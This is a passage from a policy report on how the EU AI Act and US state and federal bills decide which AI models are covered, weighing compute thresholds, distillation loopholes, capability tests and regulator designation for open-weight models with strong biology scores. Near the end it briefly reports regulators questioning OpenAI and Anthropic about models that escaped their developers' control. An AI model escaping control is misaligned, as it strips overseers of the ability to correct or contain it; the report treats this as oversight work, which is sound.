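Suppose the 30-billion-parameter student is trained on 10 billion tokens generated by a teacher that has 400 billion active parameters and took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The student's compute total depends on whether the law counts only the student's own training or also includes generating those tokens, training the teacher, or both.

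| What counts | Student's total (FLOP) | AI Act (10^25) | SB 53 and RAISE Act (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 2.7 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Also generating the teacher's answers | 2.7 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| The same, with long reasoning and 90% of answers discarded | 4.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Also the teacher's own training | 2.0 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The teacher's 10 billion tokens take 8 × 10^21 FLOP to generate, which is too little to change the rounded total. If the answers include reasoning and are 20 times as long, and the developer discards nine out of ten, the teacher has to generate 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total would still be less than half the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To reach the threshold, the teacher would have to generate about 9 trillion tokens, which would cost about $90 million at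 $10 per million tokens.

The exception is a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining, because this adds the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP calculated earlier. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so the added compute would probably put the student above the EU threshold. The student would still be well below the state thresholds.

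Counting the teacher's training compute puts the student above every threshold, but it does the same for almost any other model trained on that teacher's answers. A hobbyist could take an open model with 1 billion parameters, train it on a thousand answers for a few dollars, and end up with the same total of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The AI Act would then presume that the hobbyist's model carried systemic risk.

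Students of one teacher can differ widely in ability, as those Boizard and colleagues trained did. But a total that includes the teacher's training compute is nearly identical for all of them, so it gives almost no indication of which ones might be dangerous. There is still a reasonable argument for considering the teacher, since a stronger teacher gives a student more to learn.

Dividing the teacher's training compute among its users would not help. If the teacher generated 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime and the student trained on 10 billion of them, the student's share would be 0.01% of that compute, or only 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A minimum for the student's own training works better, and New York's $5 million figure served that purpose. A minimum in FLOP, such as 10^24, would exclude hobbyists without depending on compute rental prices.

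### Hidden teachers and indirect ones

Even with a minimum, the rule works only if someone knows which model was the teacher. A developer that reported a model from OpenAI or Anthropic as the teacher might be admitting to a breach of contract. The developer also would not know how much compute went into training a closed model. A law could presume that an undisclosed teacher was above the threshold, much as the Commission uses a default figure when the original compute is unknown, but the regulator would first have to discover that a teacher had been used.

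Regulators have little means of detecting when a developer uses distillation to avoid a compute threshold, because the lack of independent checks that Ansari describes applies here too. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This could identify suspects, but better training data would produce the same pattern. The company that runs the teacher model may have better evidence in its records of customers who bought answers in bulk, though it would not know for certain how they used the answers.

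An upper limit on the compute used to generate the answers is easier to estimate, because it can be calculated from their price. If a developer paid $100,000 for the answers and compute cost about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, generating them probably took no more than 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, unless the seller was making a loss. But that is too little compute to change whether the student model is covered.

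Many developers use several teachers. Adding up the training compute of five teachers at 3 × 10^25 FLOP each would give 1.5 × 10^26, above the state thresholds, although none of the five had passed them. Capabilities do not add up in this way, so it would make more sense to count only the teacher with the most compute. Lawmakers would then have to set how much of that teacher's text a model must be trained on before the teacher's compute counts. With no minimum, a handful of answers would be enough, but a high minimum would let developers avoid the rule by using that teacher sparingly.

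New York's clause applied only to distillation from a model that had itself used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A developer could have avoided it by distilling from an intermediate model, one already distilled from a model above those thresholds. Because some distilled models have open weights, a suitable intermediate might already be available to download. Extending the rule to every later generation of distilled models would close this route, but developers would have to trace the distillation history of models they did not make.

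The wording had other loopholes. It required the student to be smaller than the teacher, but companies often keep the size of closed models secret, and some open models already have a trillion parameters. A developer could also have the teacher grade the student's answers instead of writing its own. That is reinforcement learning, which a definition based on "supervised learning" might not cover.

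Web text now contains a great deal of model output, so a developer can train on a teacher model's answers without meaning to. The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data from the count, because developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public data. This is sensible, but it creates a loophole. A developer seems able to exclude the compute used to generate its own data by publishing the data, and a company that releases its model's weights may not mind doing so. Other developers could then train on the same data without counting that compute either.

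If a developer reaches 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP through better data and training methods alone, every counting method gives the same total, because there is no teacher model. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models when they estimated a sixfold annual improvement. Their estimate suggests that a large part of the gap comes from these improvements, which counting a teacher's compute would not affect.

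Erben and colleagues warn that each definition of which compute counts creates an incentive to design training methods that technically comply but defeat the definition's purpose. They recommend counting all compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, with specific exceptions. This rule is stable, but it would still leave the compute used to train the teacher model out of most student models' totals.

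### Lower thresholds for all models

A lower threshold avoids most of these difficulties. The developer counts only its own operations, the regulator does not have to identify the teacher model, and the rule treats distilled and efficient models alike. An AI Act threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover the example student and all six open-weight models in the earlier table. The Commission could make that change itself, but the states would have to pass new laws lowering their thresholds a hundredfold.

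A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would also cover many other models, most of which would probably give little help with biology. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 above 10^25 at the end of 2024, so the number above 10^24 would fall somewhere in between. The gap between gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder on virology questions suggests that compute would be a poor guide to which models to examine first.

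A lower threshold would also have to keep falling, as Barnett pointed out. At a tenfold annual gain in efficiency, a developer could match the example student with less than 10^24 FLOP after about five months. At the older estimate of nearly threefold, this would take about a year. Each reduction would cover more developers with less money to spend on compliance.

Erben and colleagues recommend the opposite change, raising the AI Act's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that regulators have limited capacity and should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute, and reviewing it twice a year. These proposals make sense if the purpose is to see new capabilities when they first appear. But they acknowledge that a threshold meant to capture every model at a given level of capability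 would have to move down. Since the concern about open-weight models is that a known capability will spread, raising the threshold would leave more models with that capability below it.

The burden of a lower threshold depends on the duties attached to it. Applying all of the Article 55 duties to every developer of a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would be expensive and would overload the AI Office. A duty only to report the model and its training compute would cost little, but the report would not show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

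### A threshold for one domain

Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens of sequence data. A threshold this low is easier to justify for these models than for general ones, because far fewer developers train them and their purpose is already biological. The order lasted only 15 months, which left little time to learn whether the threshold covered the right models.

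The word "mainly" made the threshold easy to avoid. A developer could add enough ordinary text to the training data that sequences no longer made up most of it, and the model would then fall under the general threshold. Counting only the operations spent on sequence data would prevent this, although the developer would have to keep separate records for each type of data.

The order's lower threshold would not have covered the open-weight language models that do well on SecureBio's tests, because those models learn mostly from text and code. A legislature could try to write an equivalent threshold for them that counts only the compute spent on biological text. If 1% of the example student's 15 trillion training tokens were about biology, that part of its training would take 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. But developers would have to decide which documents count as biology, and the count would leave out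 much of what helps a model solve laboratory problems, such as chemistry and general reasoning.

Carefully chosen data can also have an effect disproportionate to the compute used to train on it. Training a student model on ten billion tokens of laboratory advice from a strong teacher model would add only 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. A threshold low enough to cover that would also cover almost any language model trained on a few billion tokens of medical literature.

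## Coverage triggered by tested capability

Under a capability-based trigger, coverage depends on what tests show a model can do, regardless of how it was trained. The same duties would apply to a distilled model and an expensive one that perform equally well. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), argues for such triggers in biology. It deals mainly with specialised tools that predict or design proteins, which are largely outside all three laws.

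Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, took 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP to train, just above the threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that do not exist in nature, took 2.14 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/470 of the threshold. Rivera thinks designing new proteins could create more hazards than predicting structures, yet the order would have missed RFdiffusion. Rivera also points to ProteinGym, a set of benchmarks for predicting how mutations affect proteins. A small, simple model called GEMME ranked tenth of the 72 models with results on one of its main tests, ahead of some much larger ones.

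AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion do different jobs, so comparing them shows only that one compute threshold cannot rank tools across tasks. The ProteinGym result is better evidence because all 72 models were tested on the same task. Rivera accepts that performance has generally followed compute more closely in language models. The argument therefore applies to language models only in part, although gpt-oss-120b's large lead over Qwen3-Coder on virology questions supports it.

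Rivera wants CAISI to work with developers and biosecurity experts to identify capabilities of concern and set thresholds that would trigger further review. They would start with threat models, which describe who might misuse a tool and how, and use these to decide which capabilities to test for. One candidate is the ability to reliably generate viral genomes that can replicate. But Rivera concedes there is little shared understanding of the threats from biological design tools, so nobody could yet write these thresholds into a statute.

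### Four ways to write the rule

For general-purpose models, legislators could choose among four designs:

- A fixed score: the law names a test, and any model that reaches a set score is covered.
- A reference model: a model is covered if it performs as well as some other model that the law specifies.
- A duty to test: every developer above a low compute floor must test its model, but only models that fail take on the full duties.
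- The developer's knowledge: a model is covered if its developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that it has a dangerous capability.

Under the first design, a start-up that has just trained a harmless 30-billion-parameter model compares the model's score with a published number. Under the second, it also needs to know how the reference model performs. Under the third, it must run tests and report the results even though the model is harmless. Under the fourth, it has no duties unless it has reason to suspect a danger.

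### A fixed score

The closest American example of a fixed score concerns hacking. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), it gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities. The process would set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of these models may choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days.

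The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the definition to emerge from the classified process, though developers may discuss with the government whether a model is in scope. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it as of September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says that some companies received a preview but open-source developers were largely left out.

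A secret threshold is tolerable in a voluntary scheme. If the scheme were mandatory, a small developer would have to ask the government whether it was covered, while larger rivals might already know.

A published score would be much clearer, but test results are imprecise. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The newer version of the Virology Capabilities Test has 107 text-only questions, so a model that scores 40% on them has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Reducing that to three points would take about 1,000 questions, and experts have to write each one. A law would also have to specify how to treat models that score close to the threshold. Covering every model whose true score might be above the threshold would include many that are below it, while requiring near-certainty could exempt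 models that are well above it.

If a law covered models that scored above 45% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, gpt-oss-120b could be covered after one round of testing and exempt after the next. It scored 48.1% in Meta's tests, with a margin of error of at least six points. Compute thresholds also have borderline cases, but repeating the calculation gives the same answer.

### SB 1047's reference model

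California came close to adopting the second design. As introduced in February 2024, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks. A model that fell short on one benchmark would still have been covered if its general capability was otherwise similar, so a developer could not have escaped coverage by making its model do badly on a single test.

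By April, the drafters had reworded the second part to cover a model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill, explains that this was meant to keep powerful models covered as training became more efficient.

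California's rule would have covered models trained with less compute as training became more efficient, without the repeated amendments needed to keep lowering a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold a year, 10^26 operations in 2024 correspond to about 10^25 in 2025 and 10^24 in 2026. GLM-5, which Z.ai trained with about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP and released in February 2026, could plausibly have been covered. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also compares a model with others, but it uses the most advanced models at the time, so its standard rises every year, while California's would have stayed at the 2024 level.

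The main problem was that the reference model did not exist. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 FLOP. A developer would have had to estimate how well a model trained with ten times as much compute would have performed in 2024, and then predict whether its own untrained model would match it. The benchmarks also measured general performance, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre elsewhere could have fallen outside the bill's coverage.

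A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. The committee largely agreed, and asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used. Wiener promised to make the definition clearer. Instead, the June 2024 text from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped the comparison and covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

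The coalition had also objected that a definition based on size would miss smaller models that can present much greater risks than larger ones. That is a good argument against a compute threshold, but it supports testing capability. The June amendment instead made the bill more dependent on size.

A better-drafted version could have answered the complaint about vagueness by naming an existing model and a list of biology tests, and having a regulator publish the model's scores. This would work much like a fixed score, but when a test is no longer useful, the regulator could set a new threshold by running the reference model on the replacement test, without deciding again how much capability is too much. An open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b would be a good reference because its developer cannot withdraw it.

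### A duty to test above a compute floor

SB 1047 also contained a version of the third design, though its floor was high. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. These capabilities included enabling someone to make or use a biological weapon that caused mass casualties, if this would be significantly harder without such a model.

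A developer that could make a positive determination certified it under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the bill's duties. Other developers had to protect the weights, keep the ability to shut the model down and follow a written safety protocol. They also had to test the model after training, and good results could still support a positive determination. Wiener described 10^26 operations as the point at which developers should begin testing, which is close to Heim and Koessler's idea of an initial filter.

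By early June, the drafters had renamed this arrangement a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. Amendments proposed by a California Assembly committee then eliminated it. The July version covered models based on compute and cost alone and required every covered model to be assessed before release.

A similar law would need a much lower floor, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, to reach the open-weight models that score well in biology. It would still need a floor because testing every model could flag far more harmless models than concerning ones. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose developers release 2,000 open models a year, ten of which are concerning. If a test catches 90% of the concerning models and wrongly flags 5% of the others, using it on every model would flag nine concerning models and about 100 harmless ones.

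Now suppose a compute floor first reduces the 2,000 models to 100, nine of which are concerning. The test correctly flags about eight of these and wrongly flags about five others. Two concerning models go undetected, one because it is below the floor and one because the test misses it.

| Illustration | Test every model | Apply a compute floor, then test | Test every model, then retest those flagged |
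|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 2,000 | 100 | About 2,110 |
| Concerning models caught | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| False alarms | About 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Concerning models missed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of flagged models that are concerning | 8% | 64% | 62% |

Removing the floor means running 1,900 more tests and handling about 95 more false alarms to catch roughly one more concerning model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If it leads only to a closer look, 100 a year may be manageable. If it delays publication for months or triggers all the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act, removing the floor would be very hard to justify.

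The last column replaces the floor with a second test of equal accuracy, and the results are almost the same. But these results assume the two tests' errors are unrelated. Two sets of written questions would probably give wrong results for the same models, so the second test would need to be a different kind, such as a design task or a trial with people.

The floor's performance depends heavily on the assumption that nine of the ten concerning models are above it. If distillation and better data put five of them below it, testing the same 100 models would catch only four or five. Muse Glimmer's high scores for its size are a reason to set the floor cautiously. A regulator could check the floor by testing a random sample of the models below it, and lower it if any were concerning.

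### What the developer knows or believes

None of these laws or bills makes coverage depend only on what a developer knows. Such a rule would cover the company in the earlier example, which found that its model could guide a novice through producing a dangerous virus. The company would have to act on that result, while developers with no reason for concern would have no obligations under it.

A company could avoid coverage by not testing its model. Wording such as "has reason to believe" reduces this problem, because a developer could hardly claim to have suspected nothing if other testers had already found that a very similar model gave dangerous help. But a court would usually decide whether the developer had reason to believe this after release, too late to keep an open model's weights private.

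Under SB 1047's positive safety determination, by contrast, a developer that had not examined its model could not reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, so the full duties applied. This approach gives developers a strong reason to test, but it needs a compute floor; otherwise every hobbyist would have to prove their model harmless.

Under the bill, a developer that wrongly made the determination in good faith also counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. That works for a model on the developer's own servers, but if the developer had already published the weights, others could keep using the copies they had downloaded.

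A rule based on what a company knows about its model imposes so little burden that a legislature could add it to any of the other designs or to the existing compute thresholds. On its own, it would mainly cover companies conscientious enough to test.

### The FRONTIER Act bill

The main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, uses none of these designs. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing in late August for a committee to take up the bill in September.

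The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use the same definition, which excludes models trained with fewer operations, however capable they are. A Commerce Department official could raise the bill's threshold by regulation but not lower it.

That restriction is hard to reconcile with the official's instructions. The threshold is supposed to include models that present catastrophic risk, exclude those that do not, and account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. More efficient training is a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the bill would not allow that.

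A model's capability matters only after the model is covered. Large frontier developers would set their own risk thresholds and assess whether each frontier model had capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer is "large" if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A start-up with large investors and few customers could therefore qualify, which it could not under the state laws, but its smaller models would still not be covered.

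For the largest developers, licensed "independent verification organizations" would judge whether each company was managing its risks adequately. These organisations would have to show that they were independent of the industry and explain how they would keep their benchmarks up to date with new technology. They could lose their licences if their methods became obsolete. The same system could cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, though the bill does not propose that.

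### Who would test, and which version

A developer knows its own model best but has an interest in a low score. SB 1047 tried to limit this conflict of interest by requiring test procedures detailed enough for third parties to repeat. Government bodies such as CAISI can also test models. This is easier with open-weight models, because testers can run them on their own machines without sending the developer any test questions. For a test before release, the developer would have to hand over the weights or provide a secure place to run them.

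Keeping the test questions private is worth some effort. If a regulator publishes them, they will probably end up in training data, and later scores will partly reflect memory. Some of the most informative questions would also be useful to an attacker. One compromise is to publish what the test covers, the passing score and a set of harmless practice questions, while keeping the real questions secret. Developers could then estimate their results, which they cannot do with the classified cyber benchmark.

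Testers also have to decide which version of the model to examine. A binding test that counted refusals as wrong answers would reward safeguards that anyone can remove after release. Even without refusals, a careless tester may underestimate a model's capability, for example by giving it too little time to reason or no access to software tools. SB 1047 addressed this by counting a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

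Taken literally, that standard would cover almost any strong language model, because experts with enough virology data could probably turn it into a concerning one. At some point, the capability comes from their data rather than the model. The test would need a budget, such as the money and computing a plausible attacker might use. Wallace and colleagues attempted something like this for gpt-oss, but few small developers could repeat it.

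Rivera describes a case in which later training changed a model's capability. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on them. Shortly after its release, others fine-tuned it on those genomes. A test of the published version would have found little cause for concern, and a second test after the fine-tuning could have detected the change but not prevented it. Pre-release tests of open-weight models therefore have to include a margin for later modifications. The FRONTIER Act bill has a useful rule on timing, which lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that may require a new risk assessment.

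### Tests that wear out

All 13 open models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the experts on both molecular biology and human pathogens. A law that used expert performance as its threshold would now cover all of them, including models with about 30 billion parameters, and would not help a regulator decide which to examine first.

Laboratory trials have not shown that a model becomes dangerous once it beats the experts. If it did, covering every such model would be right, however inconvenient. As things stand, a legislature would be attaching heavy duties to a score whose relation to real uplift is still uncertain, and it would be difficult to raise that score later without appearing to relax the law. Putting the purpose in the statute and leaving the tests and scores to regulation would make them easier to replace, but it would give developers less certainty about the following year's rules.

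### Timing and cost

A developer can calculate training compute in advance but can test capability only once there is a model. SB 1047's drafters addressed this by asking, before training, what capabilities one could reasonably expect a model to have, which led to the complaints about vagueness. Testing after training is too late for some purposes, such as protecting the weights from theft during training.

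Testing an open-weight model after training but before release is usually soon enough, because the greatest danger begins with publication. The developer still takes a financial risk, since it might spend $5 million on training and then learn that it cannot publish the model without expensive extra work. Testing partly trained versions would give some warning.

The burden on small developers depends mostly on the kind of test, since a set of questions is far cheaper to run than a trial with people. Suppose a basic screening by an outside tester costs $20,000. That would add 0.4% to the costs of the company that spent $5 million on training, but it is more than six times what a university group would spend on fine-tuning an existing model for $3,000. Testing all 2,000 models in the earlier example would cost $40 million a year, compared with $2 million for testing only the 100 above the floor.

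SB 1047 also let developers save money by making a positive safety determination without new hazard tests. To qualify, a model had to be expected to do worse on all the relevant benchmarks than either a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or one that had already received a determination. Most small models would pass easily. Because each new model had to perform below one already cleared, the permitted capability could not rise through a series of comparisons, as it can when developers ask only whether a release adds much to existing open models. The benchmarks would have to include biology, though, or a specialized virology model with weak general scores would also pass.

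Public funding could cover the remaining cost. A government laboratory could screen models from small developers free of charge, so the developers would lose time but little money.

### Release in tiers

The designs discussed so far sort models into covered and uncovered. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that test results determine how openly a developer may release a model. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded a defined safety threshold but was valuable for science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank restrict access to their data. Another tier would let researchers work with a model in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

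National AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. The institutes might also work with intelligence agencies, using classified information to design the tests and sharing guidance that does not reveal that information.

The paper's best argument for common standards is that companies now apply their own private ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using tests that it did not fully disclose. A version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 released the same month scored higher on a general benchmark index. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, that index does not match Anthropic's tests, so R1 may have been much weaker in biology, but outsiders had no common measure to check this.

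The proposal also shifts the burden of proof to developers. Under a capability-based trigger, a model is usually free of the stricter duties until a test shows something worrying. Özcan and colleagues would have developers openly release a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. On present evidence, where the burden falls could decide many cases, because the trial by Hong and colleagues was too imprecise for a developer to prove a similar model safe or for a regulator to prove it unsafe.

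Restricted downloads are the weakest tier because every approved researcher holds a complete copy. If each recipient had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 22% with 50 recipients and 92% with 500. The controlled environment avoids this by keeping the weights with the host, but then the model is no longer open-weight and someone has to pay for the servers. Rivera notes that most academic groups that build biological design tools could not afford the servers, and suggests that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models for them.

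## Designation by a regulator

Under designation, a regulator examines an individual model and decides that the law covers it, even if no automatic rule does. Unlike a rule based on test scores, this does not require deciding in advance which tests count and what score is too high. Of the three laws, only the AI Act gives a regulator this power. Designation is the main way the EU could apply its strictest duties to an open-weight model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but the European Commission does not appear to have used it for that purpose.

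### How the EU power works

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, gives two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The second, in Article 51(1)(b), is a Commission decision, with no compute minimum, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

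The European Commission's *Article 52* contains the procedure:

1. The Commission becomes aware of a model, through its own work or through a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists.
2. It assesses the model against the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.
3. It adopts a decision designating the model. The developer takes on all the Article 55 duties and loses any open-source exemption.
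4. After six months, the developer can request a reassessment. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again.

A developer whose model passes the compute threshold can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. Article 52 provides no equivalent step for a developer whose model the Commission designates. General EU law partly makes up for this by normally requiring an authority to hear a company before taking an individual decision against it. The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the designation, but a court case does not normally suspend the decision.

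Reassessment is a poor substitute for an appeal because the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. A developer whose only objection is that the Commission misread the test results has to go to court.

Better models released in the meantime would probably count as a new reason. Suppose the Commission designates a model in January because its biology scores match those of the best available models. By July the leading models have improved, and the developer argues that its model is no longer equivalent to them. The argument fits the Act's definition, but the model would still give an attacker as much help as it did in January.

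### The scientific panel

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June, so nobody could have issued an alert before then. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission says most of them work in universities.

*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives two grounds for an alert. The panel may suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. Article 52 refers to alerts about a concrete risk. That ground is helpful for small models because the experts can raise the danger without first showing that the model is among the most advanced. The Commission would still have to apply Annex XIII before designating the model.

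Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but issuing it takes a majority of the whole panel (31 votes). The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand changes. If it asks the panel for more evidence, the two weeks start when the evidence arrives. Neither the regulation nor Article 52 sets a deadline for the designation.

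A panel member who needs a developer's confidential documents must get the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse. This matters less for open-weight models, which the experts can download and test themselves. But only the developer's records are likely to show which teacher model it used or how much compute went into reinforcement learning.

### Would a small model with strong biology scores qualify?

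Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII. The table applies it to the student model from the earlier examples, which has 30 billion parameters and was trained with 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. We assume that the student handles only text, does very well on biology tests and has 300 registered users.

| Annex XIII criterion | Mainly concerns | The student model |
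|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Size | Points against designation |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | Size | Unclear; specialised laboratory data might count in favour |
| (c) Training compute, or cost, time and energy | Size | Points against |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as biological sequences | Capability | Neutral |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, autonomy, access to tools | Capability | Points in favour |
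| (f) Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Reach | Points against |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Reach | Points against |

Under Recital 111, designation should rest on an overall assessment of the criteria, and the Act gives them no weights. If the Commission only counted the criteria met, the student would not be designated, because five of the seven concern size or reach, although (b) also mentions quality. The Commission writes in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. Both come under (e), as do evaluations of capability, so strong biology results could presumably be decisive too.

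The two reach criteria work poorly for open-weight models. People can download a model from a public website without registering with its developer, so a model with a million downloads might have no registered users. In 2025 the Commission's research service published a study of reach, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues. For biological misuse, however, reach is the wrong measure, since one capable user could be enough.

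The equivalence requirement is a bigger obstacle than the criteria because the Act's benchmark is the most advanced models. On a narrow reading, the student would have to be about as capable overall as those models, which it plainly is not. On a broader reading, it would only have to match them in one dangerous field.

The word "impact" somewhat supports the broader reading. The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted in Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health. A model that could contribute to an epidemic might therefore have an equivalent impact even if few people used it. But the definition also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, and a developer would cite that requirement in court.

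The Commission would have a reasonable case for designating an open model like Kimi K3, which came within five points of a pre-release GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The case for designating Muse Glimmer would be weaker because its score may have been much lower. Muse Glimmer still beat the experts comfortably, but the Act's standard is how a model compares with other models. Under the broader reading, a small model could qualify if its biology scores were excellent, but probably not if it only beat the experts.

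The example of biological sequences in (d) shows that the drafters had biology in mind. It would matter for a language model that also reads and writes DNA sequences, but not for specialised genome models, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

### Changing the rule for everyone

Besides designating individual models, the Commission can change the rule for every developer by adopting delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. Article 51(3) allows it to amend the compute threshold and to supplement that threshold with benchmarks. In a 2025 Q&A, the Commission said it could also introduce other thresholds alongside the existing one.

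The European Parliament and the EU governments have at least three months to object to a delegated act before it takes effect. This gives developers notice, but it makes a delegated act too slow to deal with a model that is about to be published. Article 51(3) also ties the power to adopt these acts to keeping the thresholds in line with the state of the art. A benchmark that identified the most capable models would clearly fit that purpose, but a fixed limit on biological capability set well below what the leading models can do might not.

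Article 52 separately lets the Commission specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission could use this power to count downloads as well as registered users, or to add biological tests run with a model's refusals removed. Either change would give it stronger grounds for designating a small model, but would not cover any model automatically. The requirement of equivalence would remain because it is in the Act itself.

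### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission's pages do not indicate that it had designated a model below 10^25 FLOP, received a qualified alert or adopted any of these delegated acts. Its edition of Article 51, current to 27 July 2026, still has the original threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects, one of which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Members had also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped their developers' control. The page does not mention an alert.

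The panel could have issued an alert in confidence, since its rules require it to publish opinions and recommendations but do not mention alerts. A designation would be easier to notice, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

The Commission is aware of the problem. In 2025 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that the AI Office could designate models on the basis of capabilities. Out-Law wrote that the Commission was very likely to consider a model like DeepSeek's for designation. The Commission may have done this privately. The panel did not exist until June 2026 and the Commission could not enforce the duties until August, so the lack of designations is weak evidence about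 how it will use the power.

### California and New York

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an agency designate a model. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General issue regulations adjusting the definition of the developers it covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, lists the removal of this power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other listed changes include raising the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030.

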